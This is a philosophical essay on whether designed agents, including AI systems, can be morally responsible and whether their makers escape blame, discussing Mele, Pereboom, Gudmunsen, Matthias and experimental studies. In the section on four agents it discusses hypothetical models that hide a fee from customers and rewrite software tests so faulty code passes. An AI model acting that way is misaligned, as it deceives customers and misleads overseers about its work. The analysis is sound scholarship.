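Hakli and Mäkelä remark that their argument doesn't depend on other agents having programmed the robot, because Mele's account of compulsion doesn't require the source to be an agent. Mele thinks that if an electrical field had happened to rearrange Beth's values, she would be no more autonomous than if the dean had hired brainwashers to do it. That is reasonable if the question is whether the values are hers. The dean's plotting makes him look worse, but it is harder to see how it changes her relation to what she now cares about.

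If the source needn't be an agent, though, it could be natural selection. Gudmunsen points out, while making a different argument, that people have no choice about wanting sugar and salt, and that they have evolved responses to danger and to newborn babies. The taste for sugar seems to meet every part of Mele's definition. A dieter can refuse cake for years and still like it. She didn't arrange to like it, and she liked it before she had any control over her own mind. Hunger, the fear of pain and the wish for company seem to meet the definition too.

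The premise that every robot needs some engineered values also has a human counterpart, since a baby with no inborn wants would have no motive to feed, look at faces or learn anything. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right that acting from a value it must start with and cannot shed undermines a robot's responsibility, the same reasoning could undermine human responsibility for much theft, infidelity and cowardice.

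They want to explain the common intuition that robots are not responsible in the way adult humans are, so they can't accept an argument that excuses adult humans too.

### What they could say instead

Hakli and Mäkelä are willing to call a reward function a pro-attitude because it guides what the robot does. Hunger guides what people do at least as plainly, so by the same reasoning it would be a pro-attitude too. Mele's definition could then apply to hunger even if hunger is a bodily urge and not a value.

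Their argument would be stronger if they said that people can change how they act on their drives. They tell a story about the son of a tyrannical soldier, who absorbs his father's values and kills for a living as a mercenary. After a couple of years he becomes uneasy, goes through an identity crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine such a story about a robot. The son presumably still gets hungry and frightened, but he has shed the values that made him a mercenary. So perhaps his killings, unlike everything a robot does, were not rooted in anything compelled.

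But Hakli and Mäkelä have already supposed that their robot can reflect on its values and adopt better ones, so it could have a crisis of its own. They might answer that its reflection would always return to the objective its engineers gave it. The son's reflection had to start somewhere too, though, and his unease may have come from an inborn horror of killing. If the robot's objective is so rigid that it could never come to see its work as wrong, then it lacks an ability that the son has. That would be a good reason not to hold it responsible, but it would depend on what the robot can do now. Roboticists could promise to add that ability in the next generation, which is the reply that the argument from history was supposed to avoid.

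Another reply would appeal to how control develops. A child gets some say over her character while it is still forming, and by adulthood she has accepted or resisted many of her parents' lessons. The devil's creature is complete from the start. This difference is real, and I think it explains much of people's discomfort about the devil. But whether a robot differs from a child in this way depends on how it is made. Its makers could give it a long education in which it argues with its teachers and sometimes wins, or they could finish it in one go, as the devil does. The objection applies only to the second robot, so it is not an objection to being designed.

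The remaining option is to withdraw the remark about sources and say that compulsion counts only when another agent is behind it. Inborn drives would then not count, because evolution is not an agent, but engineered drives would. Gudmunsen takes roughly this position, and accepts that Beth would meet the historical condition for autonomy if she had been changed by an electrical field that nobody had set up. Hakli and Mäkelä would then have to explain why a human maker should matter to the *agent's* responsibility when nature does not.

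### Designs that leave room

The comparison with brainwashing is most convincing when the design is narrow. Gudmunsen discusses an example from the philosopher Bartek Chomanski, who imagines artificial people with an overwhelming desire to serve human beings. They may be able to reflect on that desire, but even a determined one would probably not choose another career. Chomanski calls making such servants manipulative, because their makers decide how they will live and ignore their ability to reason about it. He doesn't conclude that the servants lack autonomy, because the theory of autonomy he assumes sets no condition on an agent's history. A servant could therefore be autonomous even if its makers had treated it badly.

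Covert manipulation doesn't always remove responsibility, so even someone who accepts a historical condition can't excuse a machine just by treating every design as covert manipulation. If somebody secretly bolts the door of a study, a person inside who is happily reading stolen letters and has no wish to leave is still responsible for reading them. The case is different if somebody secretly implants the wish to read them. A design can act on a machine in both ways, since it limits what the machine can do and also gives it its aims.

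Two simple ways of making a machine's choices less dependent on its design don't work. Adding randomness wouldn't make the choices the machine's own, because the designers would have decided when it chooses at random and what it does with the result. Letting the machine rewrite its own code is more promising, but it would have to judge each change by standards that came, at least at first, from the original design.

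This argument seems to imply that companies aren't responsible for what they do either, since they also have founders, written purposes and set procedures. Yet people blame companies all the time. A defender can reply that a company has human directors, who can bring in aims its founders never wrote down, whereas a machine has no such members. Hakli and Mäkelä instead argue that it would be unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members control whatever it does. They admit that their argument doesn't fully apply to robots, because a robot at some point begins to act without continuous human control.

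Designs probably also differ in how much they control what a machine does. A robot designed only to find out what makes people happy and help bring it about would have more freedom than Chomanski's servants. It might become a nurse, a comedian or a campaigner against its own manufacturer. Its makers have given it a general aim, as parents do when they raise a child to be kind. If people can be responsible even though others influence them all their lives, then a weak enough design may leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible too. It is unclear how weak the design would have to be, or even how to measure this. But if some designs leave enough freedom, the fact that a machine was designed isn't enough to excuse it.

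A design that surprises its makers isn't necessarily weak. The hospital's system had a narrow design, and its makers had poor foresight. They didn't intend the cancellations, but as far as we know, the system's score didn't penalize cancelling.

### What blame requires

Even if the parity reply succeeds completely, it removes only the objection that being designed rules out responsibility. Design aside, we don't blame thermostats because they lack the capacities that blame requires. A similarity between how nervous systems developed and how neural networks are made doesn't show that an AI has those capacities.

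Hakli and Mäkelä sort the capacities that philosophers have suggested into six groups:

- intentionality, which includes having beliefs and desires, and also attitudes towards those beliefs and desires;
- rationality and action, such as planning and deliberation;
- sentience, which covers consciousness, emotions and empathy;
- autonomy, including the ability to set goals and to reflect critically on values;
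- normative understanding, such as recognising a moral reason and being aware of one's own responsibility;
- sociality and personhood, which involve commitments to other people.

They don't claim that every item is necessary, or that all of them together would be enough. They think many philosophers and most roboticists would attribute simple beliefs, desires and plans to robots, but the other items are more controversial. One odd item is weakness of will, which they list under autonomy. At the end of their paper, they wonder whether robots might be too consistent and tireless to be moral agents in the full sense, because morality matters to us partly as a struggle against our own weaknesses.

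Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, report that philosophers disagree about the exact conditions of moral agency, but that most of them think present-day robots and AI systems fail to meet them. That was the majority view before language models could discuss the ethics of cancelling a scan, so it doesn't settle whether current models meet those conditions. A model can now explain clearly why an urgent patient should come first, which the robots of 2019 mostly could not do. It may be responding to the reason, or it may only be producing what people tend to say about such cases, and the parity argument doesn't help us decide which.

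Gudmunsen thinks a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be generally responsible for its actions, but doesn't have to be conscious. He accepts that designed agents could in principle meet both requirements, and much of his thesis is about how to build a machine that can be responsible. He still concludes that no existing designed system is responsible.

Gogoshin requires much less for responsibility, based on how praise and blame work. We can't see other people's motives, so we mostly judge what they do. Blame also works largely by being unpleasant. If a friend breaks a promise to help you move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, your resentment stings, and he may keep his next promise just to avoid it, even though the promise itself is a reason to keep it. Gogoshin concludes that blame trains people to behave well but does little directly to make them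 act for the right reasons. On this view, responsible agency therefore requires only the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms. A robot with that capacity would be a responsible agent, although it might not be autonomous.

This makes it much easier for a machine to be responsible, but it has a strange consequence for people. Gogoshin accepts that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the relevant capacity, whatever we usually say about them. A lifelong swindler would then be less responsible than an honest person who cheats once. It seems more natural to say that the swindler could have behaved decently and didn't care to.

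Another problem is whether a robot could respond to blame. On one common view, to blame somebody is to address them, and they should respond by feeling guilty, apologising and making amends. Gogoshin grants that the robots we can foresee would feel neither the sting of blame nor guilt, though they might go through the motions of an apology. The proposed solution separates being responsible from being a suitable target of active blame, so that a robot could be responsible even if blaming it were always pointless. This position is coherent, but it offers little to the injured patient, who wants somebody to answer for the missed scan.

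Even Gogoshin's standard wouldn't make the hospital's system responsible. The system drops urgent patients whenever doing so shortens the list, so it doesn't reliably follow the norms that apply to anyone who books scans.

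## Whether a human maker differs from nature in a way that matters

Philosophers of free will have also asked why a human maker should matter to an agent's own responsibility when nature doesn't. They test their answers on imaginary people whom someone designed before birth.

### Ernie and Plum

In one of Alfred Mele's stories, a goddess called Diana lives in a universe where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She knows enough about both to predict what any arrangement of atoms will lead to. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control. Thirty years later, he thinks carefully, decides a certain act is best and performs it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

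As Gudmunsen reports, the philosopher Patrick Todd thinks the story shows at most that Ernie isn't responsible for this one act. Mele also has a version in which Diana plans everything Ernie ever does.

Derk Pereboom's designers are less powerful than Diana. A team of neuroscientists programs a man called Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often, though not always, reasons selfishly. Years later, his selfish reasoning leads him to kill White, as the team intended. He doesn't act on an irresistible desire, and he can generally regulate his behavior by moral reasons. Gudmunsen points out that these neuroscientists are fallible, which makes them more like real designers than Diana is.

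Mele's story features in an argument for incompatibilism, the view that nobody is responsible for anything if earlier causes settle everything.

1. Ernie is not morally responsible for what he does.
2. Ernie does not differ in any way that matters from an ordinary person in a universe where earlier causes settle everything.
3. So ordinary people in such a universe are not morally responsible either.

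Pereboom argues for the same conclusion with four cases in which a man named Plum kills someone. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum directly when he is an adult. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trains him to be selfish, and in the fourth, ordinary causes make him selfish without anybody planning it. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference. He says it would be unprincipled to hold Plum responsible merely because forty years passed between the programming and the killing instead of a few seconds.

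Diana's foresight is a bigger assumption than it looks. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that even if earlier causes determine everything, it doesn't follow that anyone could predict the future perfectly in a world with laws like ours. No AI developer can predict what a model will do thirty years ahead.

These arguments apply to people as well as machines. If they succeed, neither Ernie nor ordinary people in a universe like Diana's are responsible, and the comparison between a person and an AI system still holds. Anyone who wants to excuse designed agents but still blame ordinary people has to accept the first premise and reject the second.

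### Holding Ernie responsible

People can reject the argument's first premise, which the philosopher Michael McKenna called the hard-line reply, or its second, which he called the soft-line reply.

Frankfurt would hold even the brainwashed Beth responsible, and he thinks designed people can be responsible too. He sees no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent.

Gary Watson doesn't see how a person's control could depend on whether nature or somebody's purpose determined what she does. If one kind of determination took away her freedom, he thinks, the other would too. He also suggests that a history of design seems to rule out responsibility only because we describe it in the abstract and leave out what the designers made. Some designed agents will lack a capacity that responsibility requires, and others won't.

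Fischer takes the hard line only about design from the start, so he holds Plum responsible in the second of Pereboom's cases but not in the first. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer distinguishes the cases by whether the process behind the decision is Plum's own. Fischer thinks that what a creator intended long ago makes no difference to whether the creature is responsible now.

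If the hard line is right, an AI system can never escape blame just by pointing to its makers. McKenna prefers the hard line because soft-line replies tend not to last: when someone proposes a feature that ordinary people have and manipulated people lack, a defender of the argument can usually rewrite the story so that the manipulated person has it too. But many philosophers find it very hard to believe that Ernie is fully responsible for carrying out Diana's plan, and they have kept looking for a difference between him and ordinary people.

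### A maker with a plan

Diana wanted Ernie to do what he did, and nature doesn't want anything. Robyn Repko Waller builds a test on this difference. In her view, a person deserves less blame or praise for an act than she otherwise would if three things are true:

- another agent effectively intended her to do it;
- that agent brought it about by intervening;
- she did not intentionally get the other agent to have that intention.

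The third condition deals with people who arrange their own manipulation, like the smoker who pays a hypnotist.

Gudmunsen objects that a manipulator can cause things without intending them. Suppose Diana foresees that carrying the zygote will give Mary a new value, which will lead Mary to do something in twenty years. Diana doesn't care about this side effect. Gudmunsen thinks Diana has still manipulated Mary, and that Mary has the same excuse as Ernie.

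Fischer's objection is more damaging. Suppose Diana assembles the same zygote by accident. Ernie grows up with the same character, thinks the same thoughts and performs the same act. If he is responsible in this story, it is hard to see how Diana's plan could excuse him in the other one, since the plan is a fact about her and he knows nothing about it.

The same objection applies to AI models. Two companies could train models with identical weights, one hoping that its model would flatter customers and the other not having thought about it. On Waller's test, only the first model has a partial excuse for its flattery. That seems an odd difference between two copies of the same model, even if the first company's hope is a good reason to think worse of the company.

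### The strongest cause

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have also looked for a difference in the strength of causes. In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Tierney and Glick set out Deery and Nahmias's six-step proposal using two men who each find a wallet. Danny's parents conceived him in the ordinary way in 1986. Thirty years later he finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID, thinks about it for a while and keeps the money. Manny lives exactly the same life and also keeps the money, but Diana assembled his zygote to make sure that he would.

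1. One thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. If Danny had decided to hand in the wallet, there would have been no theft, so his decision caused the theft. The same is true of Manny.
2. Some causes have stronger links with their effects than others. Tierney and Glick distinguish two kinds of strength. A link is *reliable* if it lets us predict the effect for many different settings of the cause while the circumstances stay the same. It is *stable* if it survives many changes in the circumstances.
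3. The causal source of an act is the cause with the strongest link to it.
4. Danny would carry out his decision in rain or snow, and whether the wallet was black or brown, though not if a police officer turned up. No earlier event has a stronger link with the theft, so his decision is its source.
5. Manny's decision has exactly the same link with his theft. But Diana's decision has a more stable one, because she would have built the zygote to allow for the police officer. So her decision is the source.
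6. People are free and responsible only if their own decision is the source of what they do. Danny meets this condition and Manny doesn't.

Marius Usher, who has a similar theory, disagrees with the fifth step. Diana acts thirty years before the theft, so if it happens to rain that day, she can no longer do anything about it. Tierney and Glick reply that in a universe where it was going to rain, Diana would have planned for rain from the start.

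Real developers lack Diana's foresight, but unlike her they don't have to get everything right at the start. They can test a model, find that it behaves badly in some situation, and train it again. This gives them some of the stability that Diana gets from knowing the future, at least for conduct they notice.

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that the two kinds of strength can conflict. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision has the more reliable link with the murder, since she could have chosen among many methods and days, and we could have predicted from each choice how the victim would die. The boss's decision has the more stable link, because the assassin would still carry out the contract if she had a cold, and if she failed, the boss could hire someone else.

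If a source has to come first on both measures, this murder has no source and neither of them is responsible, which is absurd. If coming first on either measure is enough, Manny is a source of his theft, because his decision is just as reliable a cause as Diana's. He then no longer differs from Danny. The result is the same if being a source is a matter of degree, because Manny's and Danny's decisions are equally strongly linked to their thefts. Manny is then as much a source as Danny, even if Diana is more of a source than Manny.

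Deery and Nahmias could reply that stability decides the matter, but Tierney and Glick offer a counterexample. A driver who isn't paying attention hits a pothole and crashes. He wouldn't have crashed if he had been watching the road, or if someone had filled the hole. But the pothole might have caused a crash in a wider range of circumstances than his inattention would have, which would make it the causal source. The driver would then not be responsible, though he plainly is. The council may be able to use stability to work out which repair would prevent the most crashes, but not who deserves the blame.

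Deery and Nahmias also concede that if Diana couldn't ensure that Manny would steal the money, her decision might not be the source of the theft, and they would then take the hard line about him. Developers often can't ensure what a model will do, so even on this soft-line theory, being designed doesn't always excuse an agent.

### When only other agents count

Gudmunsen agrees about the pothole and changes the rule to deal with it. Under his condition, Agentless Sources, an agent isn't responsible for an act whose causal source is *another agent's action*. A pothole isn't an agent, so the driver has no excuse. The other agent doesn't need to have intended the act, which gives Gudmunsen the result he wants about Mary.

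Deery and Nahmias suggest that if the noise of a lawnmower is the causal source of someone's walking past a person in need, the walker may be less responsible. On Gudmunsen's condition, natural noise could never reduce the walker's responsibility. But a lawnmower usually has someone pushing it, and if that person's mowing has the strongest link with what the walker does, the condition seems to excuse the walker completely, even though it wouldn't excuse him at all if the noise came from an equally loud waterfall.

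Tierney and Glick's second version of the crash also causes trouble. A passing heavy truck makes the crash much worse, although its driver is alert and careful. Her driving might have a more stable link with the crash than the other driver's inattention does. She is an agent, so the new rule seems to excuse the inattentive driver. Gudmunsen could say that the truck driver is the source of the crash but not of the other driver's inattention. But the pothole wasn't the source of his inattention either, so on this reading the original case gave no reason to restrict the rule to agents.

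The restriction doesn't help with the assassin either. If stability determines the source, the boss is the source of what the assassin does, and the assassin has an excuse. Gudmunsen thinks that problems about weighing different kinds of strength can be solved in principle. He also accepts that two equally strong sources can share responsibility. Shared responsibility would be a sensible verdict on the boss and the assassin, but we would then need to explain why Ernie doesn't share responsibility with Diana.

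It is also unclear why the restriction should matter. Deery and Nahmias care about causal sources because a person seems not to control her conduct when it depends most strongly on something outside her. That reason applies to natural causes as much as to people, so Gudmunsen, who exempts natural causes, needs a different one. He appeals to how we ordinarily assign responsibility. He says that someone who happens to be born in Nazi Germany doesn't lose responsibility through bad luck, but would lose it if another agent had arranged an equivalent situation and was the causal source of what that person did in it. Psychologists can test whether people ordinarily judge this way.

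### Whether parents fail the test

Parents are agents who create a person and spend years trying to influence her. Agentless Sources would be useless if it excused everyone who had parents.

Gudmunsen has a good answer about conception, which is that parents who decide to have a child don't choose the child's genes. Cellular processes, chance and evolution determine those, so the parents' decision is only weakly linked to what the child later does. Jürgen Habermas thought we can see ourselves as authors of our own lives because we grow naturally in this way, and he objected to genetic engineering for that reason. Gudmunsen doesn't go as far. He thinks a person with one gene edited to protect against cancer would still be responsible for their actions.

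Upbringing has stronger effects, but Gudmunsen says they are usually limited to particular traits. Your parents may have caused some of your habits and tastes, and you may not be autonomous in those respects, but enough of your conduct remains your own. Evolved drives also offer some protection, because anyone who wants to control a child has to overcome her hunger, fear and curiosity as well as her reasoning. A cult that indoctrinates children from birth may overcome all of these, and Gudmunsen thinks those children will probably not be responsible for much of what they do.

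This works for average parents, but less well for unusually determined ones. Suppose a couple want above all to raise an honest daughter. Whenever one method fails they try another, and they would have moved to a different town if her friends had been a bad influence. She grows up, finds Danny's wallet and returns it. The more persistent and adaptable her parents were, the more stable the link between their decision and her honesty, and the more they resemble Diana. But it would be strange to give her less credit than an equally honest daughter whose parents made no such effort.

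Gudmunsen could reply that the daughter's own judgement still has the strongest link with her act, because she can respond to considerations her parents never thought of. That is probably true of most adults. But it is a fact about what she can do now, and someone who takes the hard line would say that her present abilities were what mattered all along.

### Gudmunsen's two positions

In his 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen concludes that most design undermines autonomy, because designers would have shaped their materials differently in different conditions. Someone designing a golf ball for the moon, for example, would make it heavier to allow for the weaker gravity. This adaptability gives designers a strong causal link to what their products do. Gudmunsen applies the conclusion to all existing designed systems and to the usual methods of machine learning. He thinks it probably also covers methods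 that engineers call evolutionary, because the designers' actions are still more strongly linked to the result than the evolutionary process is.

Gudmunsen considers several ways to avoid the problem. Musiał, another philosopher, proposes choosing an artificial person's desires at random, but Gudmunsen points out that somebody would have to write the list of desires to choose from. Generating the desires themselves at random would weaken the designer's influence, but he doubts that this could produce a coherent agent. A designer could also try to make an agent free to choose its own purposes. The designer would still have to give it a particular brain and eyes, and Gudmunsen thinks the details of its actions would trace back to those decisions. He would prefer artificial agents to evolve, provided the people who set up the process did not steer it too closely.

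Part of Gudmunsen's view seems too strict. Gudmunsen says that a designed agent's inability to fly counts against its autonomy if somebody built it that way, whereas our own inability to fly doesn't count against ours. But a robot's lack of wings doesn't explain why it told a lie. Limits on what an agent can do don't determine which of the remaining options it chooses, and whether the choice was its own seems to depend only on how it chose among them.

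*Designing responsible agents*, his 2025 paper, focuses instead on arguing that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility. He goes through the replies to cases like Ernie's and finds that each is compatible with designing a responsible agent, although some constrain the designer much more severely than others.

This doesn't contradict the thesis, which already allowed that some designed agents could be responsible. But the thesis defended one soft-line condition and judged existing systems by it, whereas the later paper leaves the choice of reply open. If Frankfurt is right, engineers only have to build an agent with the right present capacities. But if Agentless Sources is right, they must also keep their own decisions from being the causal source of most of what the agent does, and ordinary training may well fail that requirement. On both of Gudmunsen's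 positions, being designed doesn't by itself settle whether an agent is responsible, which is all the parity argument claims.

### Four agents

The tests give the most conflicting results for AI systems that misbehave. Suppose a company trains a sales model to hide a fee from customers, and the model hides it. Another company asks a coding model to write a program that passes a set of software tests, and the model rewrites the tests so that a faulty program passes, which the company never wanted. Assume for the sake of argument that both models have every capacity that blame requires. The table shows whether each agent's origin excuses it.

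| Agent | Hard line | Another agent intended the act | Something outside the agent is the causal source | Another agent's action is the causal source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie | No excuse | Partial excuse, because Diana planned the act | Excuse, because her decision has the strongest link with it | Excuse, for the same reason |
| An ordinarily raised person | No excuse | No excuse, unless someone planned the act and brought it about | Usually no excuse | Usually no excuse, and never because of natural causes alone |
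| The model that hides the fee | No excuse | Partial excuse, because its makers planned the act | Probably an excuse, if they would have retrained it until it hid the fee | Probably an excuse, for the same reason |
| The model that cheats | No excuse | No excuse, because nobody wanted it to cheat | Depends on how strongly its makers' choices predict the cheating | Depends on the same thing, though Gudmunsen's thesis would excuse it |

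The answer for the cheating model depends on how it was trained. If its makers rewarded it whenever the tests passed and never checked how it passed them, training would probably have produced cheating across a wide range of tasks and circumstances. Their choice of reward would then have a very stable link with the cheating, even though they hated the result. If they looked for cheating and penalised it, and the model cheats only in some rare situation, their choices are a poor guide to what it does, and its own decision may be a better guide. The hospital's appointment system seems more like the first case.

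Under a test based on intentions, an AI system can be excused when it does what its makers wanted, but not when it acts against their wishes. We treat employees in roughly the same way, since they can sometimes plead that they were following orders. But an employee understands the order and could refuse it, while a trained model may never have received one.

### What people judge

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people care about a plan in the background. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), gave 78 adults in the United States a story about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores in the 1950s. Hungry industrial workers then hear on the news that a nearby village has plenty of food, and they raid it and kill innocent people. In one version the government planned all this to start a war, without the workers knowing, and in the other it destroyed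 the food by mistake.

People who read about the plan agreed less strongly that the workers deserved blame, averaging 4.35 compared with 5.32 among those who read about the mistake. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as medium-sized.

In a second study, with 334 people, the government always intended the workers to attack one village, and the workers attacked either that village or a different one. Average blame for the workers was 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they attacked the other. This effect was much smaller than in the first study, at 0.22 standard deviations. But the government had done exactly the same things in both cases and received almost exactly the same blame, so the workers' lower score was not just a result of blame moving from them to the government.

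Phillips and Shaw looked for the reason in four more samples of 123 to 405 people, using three additional stories in most of them. People who read about a plan were more likely to say that the planner *made* the others act. This judgement statistically accounted for part of the drop in blame, but judgements of how badly the planner had behaved did not. People also did not think that the situation itself, such as the food shortage, had pushed the workers any harder when someone had planned it.

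These studies compare a planned human cause with an accidental one. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) also includes causes with no person behind them. It reports seven experiments with 480 people each. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he knocks over a table to kill Cedric, who is sitting opposite. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, which splashes onto the businessman. He would rather kill someone than get scalded, so he again knocks over the table to kill Cedric.

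Participants rated the businessman's causal role, free will, moral responsibility and blame on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. Across all the stories of this kind, characters who killed intentionally scored 3.52 when a human manipulated them and 5.74 when something non-human prompted them. But the versions also differ in that only the tourist has a plan, and in that the drug gives the businessman a new desire while the splash just gives him a reason to move.

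The other experiments help to separate these differences. When both the tourist and the businessman act by accident, the businessman's average rating is 2.75, compared with 2.77 in the pigeon version. So having a human at the start of the chain made no difference by itself, although scores that low left little room for a difference. In another experiment, the tourist never intends to make the businessman jump up, but in one version foresees that the nut will do so. Foresight didn't significantly change the businessman's rating either. This is awkward for Gudmunsen, who thinks that Diana's foresight is enough to excuse Mary and that his condition matches ordinary practice. He could fairly answer that someone who drops a nut has far less control over what happens next than Diana has.

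The biggest effect came from what Murray and Lombrozo call bypassing, getting someone to act by going around their own reasoning and desires, as the drug does. In the last experiment, the first person always intends the death. People who killed intentionally scored 5.42 if the first person had only changed their surroundings and 3.63 if the first person had bypassed their reasoning and desires. In the previous two experiments, scores were about 0.4 and 0.6 lower when an intention was added without bypassing. Differences of that size need some caution, because what looks like the same combination of conditions scored 4.87 in one experiment and 5.42 in the next.

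Natural causes can also bypass a person's reasoning. Murray and Lombrozo describe a 2013 study by Adam Feltz, based on Pereboom's cases, that compared interference by neuroscientists with the effects of a brain tumour. People excused Plum, the man in those cases, significantly less when a tumour was responsible for what he did than when an agent was. This held both for direct control and for indirect interference through his genes. Of these results, this is the closest to a comparison between a designer and nature, and it suggests that people treat the two differently.

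It doesn't show that they are right to. Most of the experiments also concern adults who already have values of their own. Their subjects are therefore closer to Beth, whose values the brainwashers replaced, than to Ernie or a newly trained model, which had no earlier values to bypass. And the hungry workers faced the same shortage and heard the same news whether or not the government had a plan. A worker who learned of the plan years later would have a new reason to be angry with the government, but he would learn nothing new about what he was thinking when he joined the raid.

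## Whether the analogy excuses the makers of AI

The worker can be angry with the government because it could have left the food stores alone. If a drought had emptied them, he would have had nobody to be angry with. According to the excuse argument, the makers of an AI system are like the drought, because they are to the system what nature is to us, and nobody blames nature for what people do.

### Why nobody blames nature

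Whether the analogy excuses the makers of AI depends on why nature escapes blame. In *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products*, Douglas, Howard and Lacey (2021) reserve the term "capacity responsibility" for those who control their actions and are aware of them and their consequences. Natural selection helped cause much human violence, but it lacks this kind of control and awareness.

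The people who built the hospital's appointment system could think about what might happen if they scored it on the length of the waiting list, and they could have chosen to score it on something else. So the analogy fails Bartha's test, because nature's excuse depends on its lack of foresight and choice, and the makers have both.

The argument would be no stronger if a god had designed human beings. Believers do ask why that god isn't to blame for murders, and theologians often answer that freedom is valuable enough to give to people who will sometimes misuse it. The makers of an AI system could borrow this defence, but it is hard to see what valuable freedom a booking system gains from being able to cancel urgent scans.

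Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, considers a similar comparison between dogs and robots. To the objection that natural selection designed dogs just as people design machines, Balogh replies that a design matters to responsibility only if it came from "a demonstrably volitional entity with specific and demonstrable intent". This condition separates a company from nature, but it is too strict. Nobody intended the cancelled scans, so if blame required a specific intention, the makers would be as blameless as nature. But we also blame people for what they failed to think about, as when a driver reverses without looking, and a force of nature can't be careless in that way.

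### What makers cannot predict

A defender of the excuse argument can grant all this and say that, once training begins, the makers have little more foresight than nature about how their creation will turn out.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes the best case for excusing the makers, though he argues from control and not from a comparison with nature. He starts with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the buyer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. You are responsible if you burn your house down while using a candle in the ordinary way, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

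Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. Matthias describes how the engineer gradually loses control. An engineer who writes a program line by line can find and fix any error, but one who trains a neural network can only test it from outside. If the machine keeps learning by trial and error after it is sold, the engineer has to allow the mistakes it will make while learning. In genetic programming, an artificial process of evolution writes the program instead of the engineer.

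In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great financial cost. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, since it could not have predicted or prevented this particular failure. He calls this problem the responsibility gap. We could close it by giving up machines that learn, but he considers that unrealistic.

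He compares such failures to the loss of a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, for which nobody is at fault and society shares the cost. This comparison comes close to the excuse argument's conclusion because it treats the machine's actions like bad weather.

### What makers can still choose

Matthias concedes in a note that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without properly warning of their dangers. He calls this a different point, and it is, but it damages the excuse argument because it gives us something to blame the makers for. People are often to blame for harms they could not have predicted in detail. For example, someone who fires a rifle through a hedge is to blame if the bullet hits a person, even though they couldn't have known whom it would hit.

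Matthias also thinks that statistics don't help, because even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, that doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work on a particular day. But a maker deciding whether to release a system needs to know how often it will fail, not whether it will fail on a particular day. Suppose tests show that the hospital's system wrongly cancels one urgent scan in a thousand, and the hospital books 20,000 urgent scans a year. The makers should expect about 20 wrongful cancellations a year, and being unable to predict which patients would be affected would be a poor excuse.

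Makers also have control through the objective they choose. In Matthias's example, the lift's objective is to minimise the total time that people spend waiting. Suppose that under one plan 30 people wait a minute each, and under another 29 people don't wait at all and one waits 29 minutes. The totals are 30 and 29 minutes, so a lift scored on the total would follow the second plan. If the manufacturer had instead scored it on the sum of the squares of the waiting times, the scores would be 30 and 841, and the lift would follow the first plan. To choose this objective, the manufacturer needn't foresee the executive or his meeting, only that a low total can include one very long wait. Similarly, the length of a waiting list doesn't show whether a patient is missing from it.

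Another of Matthias's examples shows a maker choosing well. A program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images will make mistakes, and its programmer can't say which. But the programmer set it up to hardly ever miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms.

Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to products that a computer has helped to design, such as aircraft parts and spacecraft antennas. Engineers often design these with evolutionary algorithms, and the results can surprise them. The developers still decide which designs the algorithm can search through, and people decide how to score them. A part may perform well in a simulation but break in use because the simulation left out some of the physics. The product designer must answer for the specification, and the software's developers for the software. Either may be to blame if their explanation reveals negligence.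 The developers are not to blame for a fault that nobody could have foreseen, but they must correct the software so that it doesn't happen again.

Douglas and colleagues conclude that there is no responsibility gap. This conclusion depends partly on what counts as a gap, since they agree that nobody deserves blame for a fault nobody could have foreseen, which was the case that worried Matthias. They show that such cases are rarer than he suggests, and that somebody has duties even then. They also say in passing that the software itself might be to blame, which is hard to reconcile with their view that only the people involved have capacity responsibility.

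The duty to correct faults also means that makers can't keep using ignorance as an excuse. The makers of the hospital's system might claim that nobody could have foreseen the first cancelled scan, but once they know about it, they can't say the same about the next one.

Matthias answers those who blame makers for releasing unpredictable machines at all by saying that we can't do without such machines. He may be right about the cancer program. It is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, where patients may be better off with a program that makes mistakes than with no diagnosis. A maker who builds it carefully and warns people about its limits may have done nothing wrong. But a hospital doesn't need an unpredictable system to book scans, because a competent clerk can do it by telephone. If the makers of a booking system can't predict what it will do to urgent patients, they have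 a reason not to let it handle those patients.

A harder objection to blaming people for taking risks is that they can't fully control the results. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Robert Sparrow's argument that if we hold the officer who orders the use of autonomous weapons responsible for what they do, the officer will sometimes be entirely responsible for actions he could not control. We can answer that the officer controlled the order, and blame him for that. But suppose two companies release equally untested systems, and only one of the systems hurts anybody. If we blame the companies only for the release, they deserve equal blame, though many people would put more blame on the company whose system did the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. It arises for drunk drivers as much as for AI companies, so it doesn't help anyone who wants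 to excuse only the companies.

### Gaps in blame, punishment and answers

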